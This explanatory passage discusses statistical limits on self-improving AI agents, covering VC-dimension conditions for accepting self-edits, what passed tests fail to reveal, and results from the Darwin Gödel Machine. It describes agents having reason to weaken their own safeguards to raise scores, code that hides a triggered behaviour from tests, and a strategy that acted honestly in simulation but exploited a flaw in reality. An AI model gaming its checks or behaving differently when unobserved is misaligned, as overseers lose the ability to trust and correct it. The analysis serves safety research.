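Each edit in a series can improve an agent's test score, yet together the edits can leave it unable to learn from the data it has. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this conflict the utility-learning tension. They illustrate it with an agent that uses a polynomial to separate two kinds of points on a line and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. A polynomial of degree nine can reproduce any labelling of ten points, even a random one, so a perfect score on those points is no evidence that the agent will classify new ones correctly.

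The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that learning from limited data remains possible for every data distribution if and only if the VC dimension of all the rules the agent can reach through its edits, taken together, stays below some fixed bound. They propose two conditions for accepting an edit. The new rule must belong to a class with a fixed cap $K$ on its VC dimension, and it must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least

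$$2\varepsilon + \tau, \qquad \varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples, $\delta$ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and $\tau$ the smallest true improvement worth having. Leaving aside an unspecified constant, suppose that $K$ is 10, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\tau$ is 1 percentage point. Accepting an edit that reduces the validation error by 5 points then takes about 32,500 examples. This is far more than 1,560 because the guarantee covers any number of edits tested on the same examples.

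The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot weaken the two conditions. An agent seeking a higher score has a reason to raise the cap or lower the required margin, so the conditions must be protected, and so must whatever protects them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin do not claim to solve this regress. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can edit their own code but not the archive or the rule that selects parents.

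### What a passed test covers

A test estimates average performance on tasks like those in the test. Suppose new code fails disastrously in one situation in 10,000. The probability of seeing no failures in 1,560 random trials is about 86 per cent. If the failure requires a situation that never occurs in the test, no number of trials will reveal it. For example, a program that behaves like the old code until it first takes B passes every test in which it takes only A.

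How far an improvement carries over to other tasks has to be measured, and transfer in one direction may not predict transfer in the other. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, close to the 30.7 per cent scored by the agent developed on Polyglot itself. Little carried over in the other direction. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the initial agent, while the agent developed on SWE-bench gained 30 points.

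Tests also miss properties that the score does not measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, selecting for high scores could make unsafe behaviour worse with each generation. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran with time limits and restricted network access. Short tests may also miss a loss that matters only later. For example, a learner might move to a machine with a fixed, finite memory that is enough for every task in the test. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that such a move can make a learnable problem unlearnable, although the description of its possible rules stays the same.

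Finally, the test environment may differ from the real one in ways that the new code can detect. The evolution strategy in Langlois and Everitt's experiment learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. A designer can make the test more realistic, but testing in a copy is useful because mistakes there can be undone. The test therefore still differs from situations where mistakes are irreversible, which include some of the most important ones.
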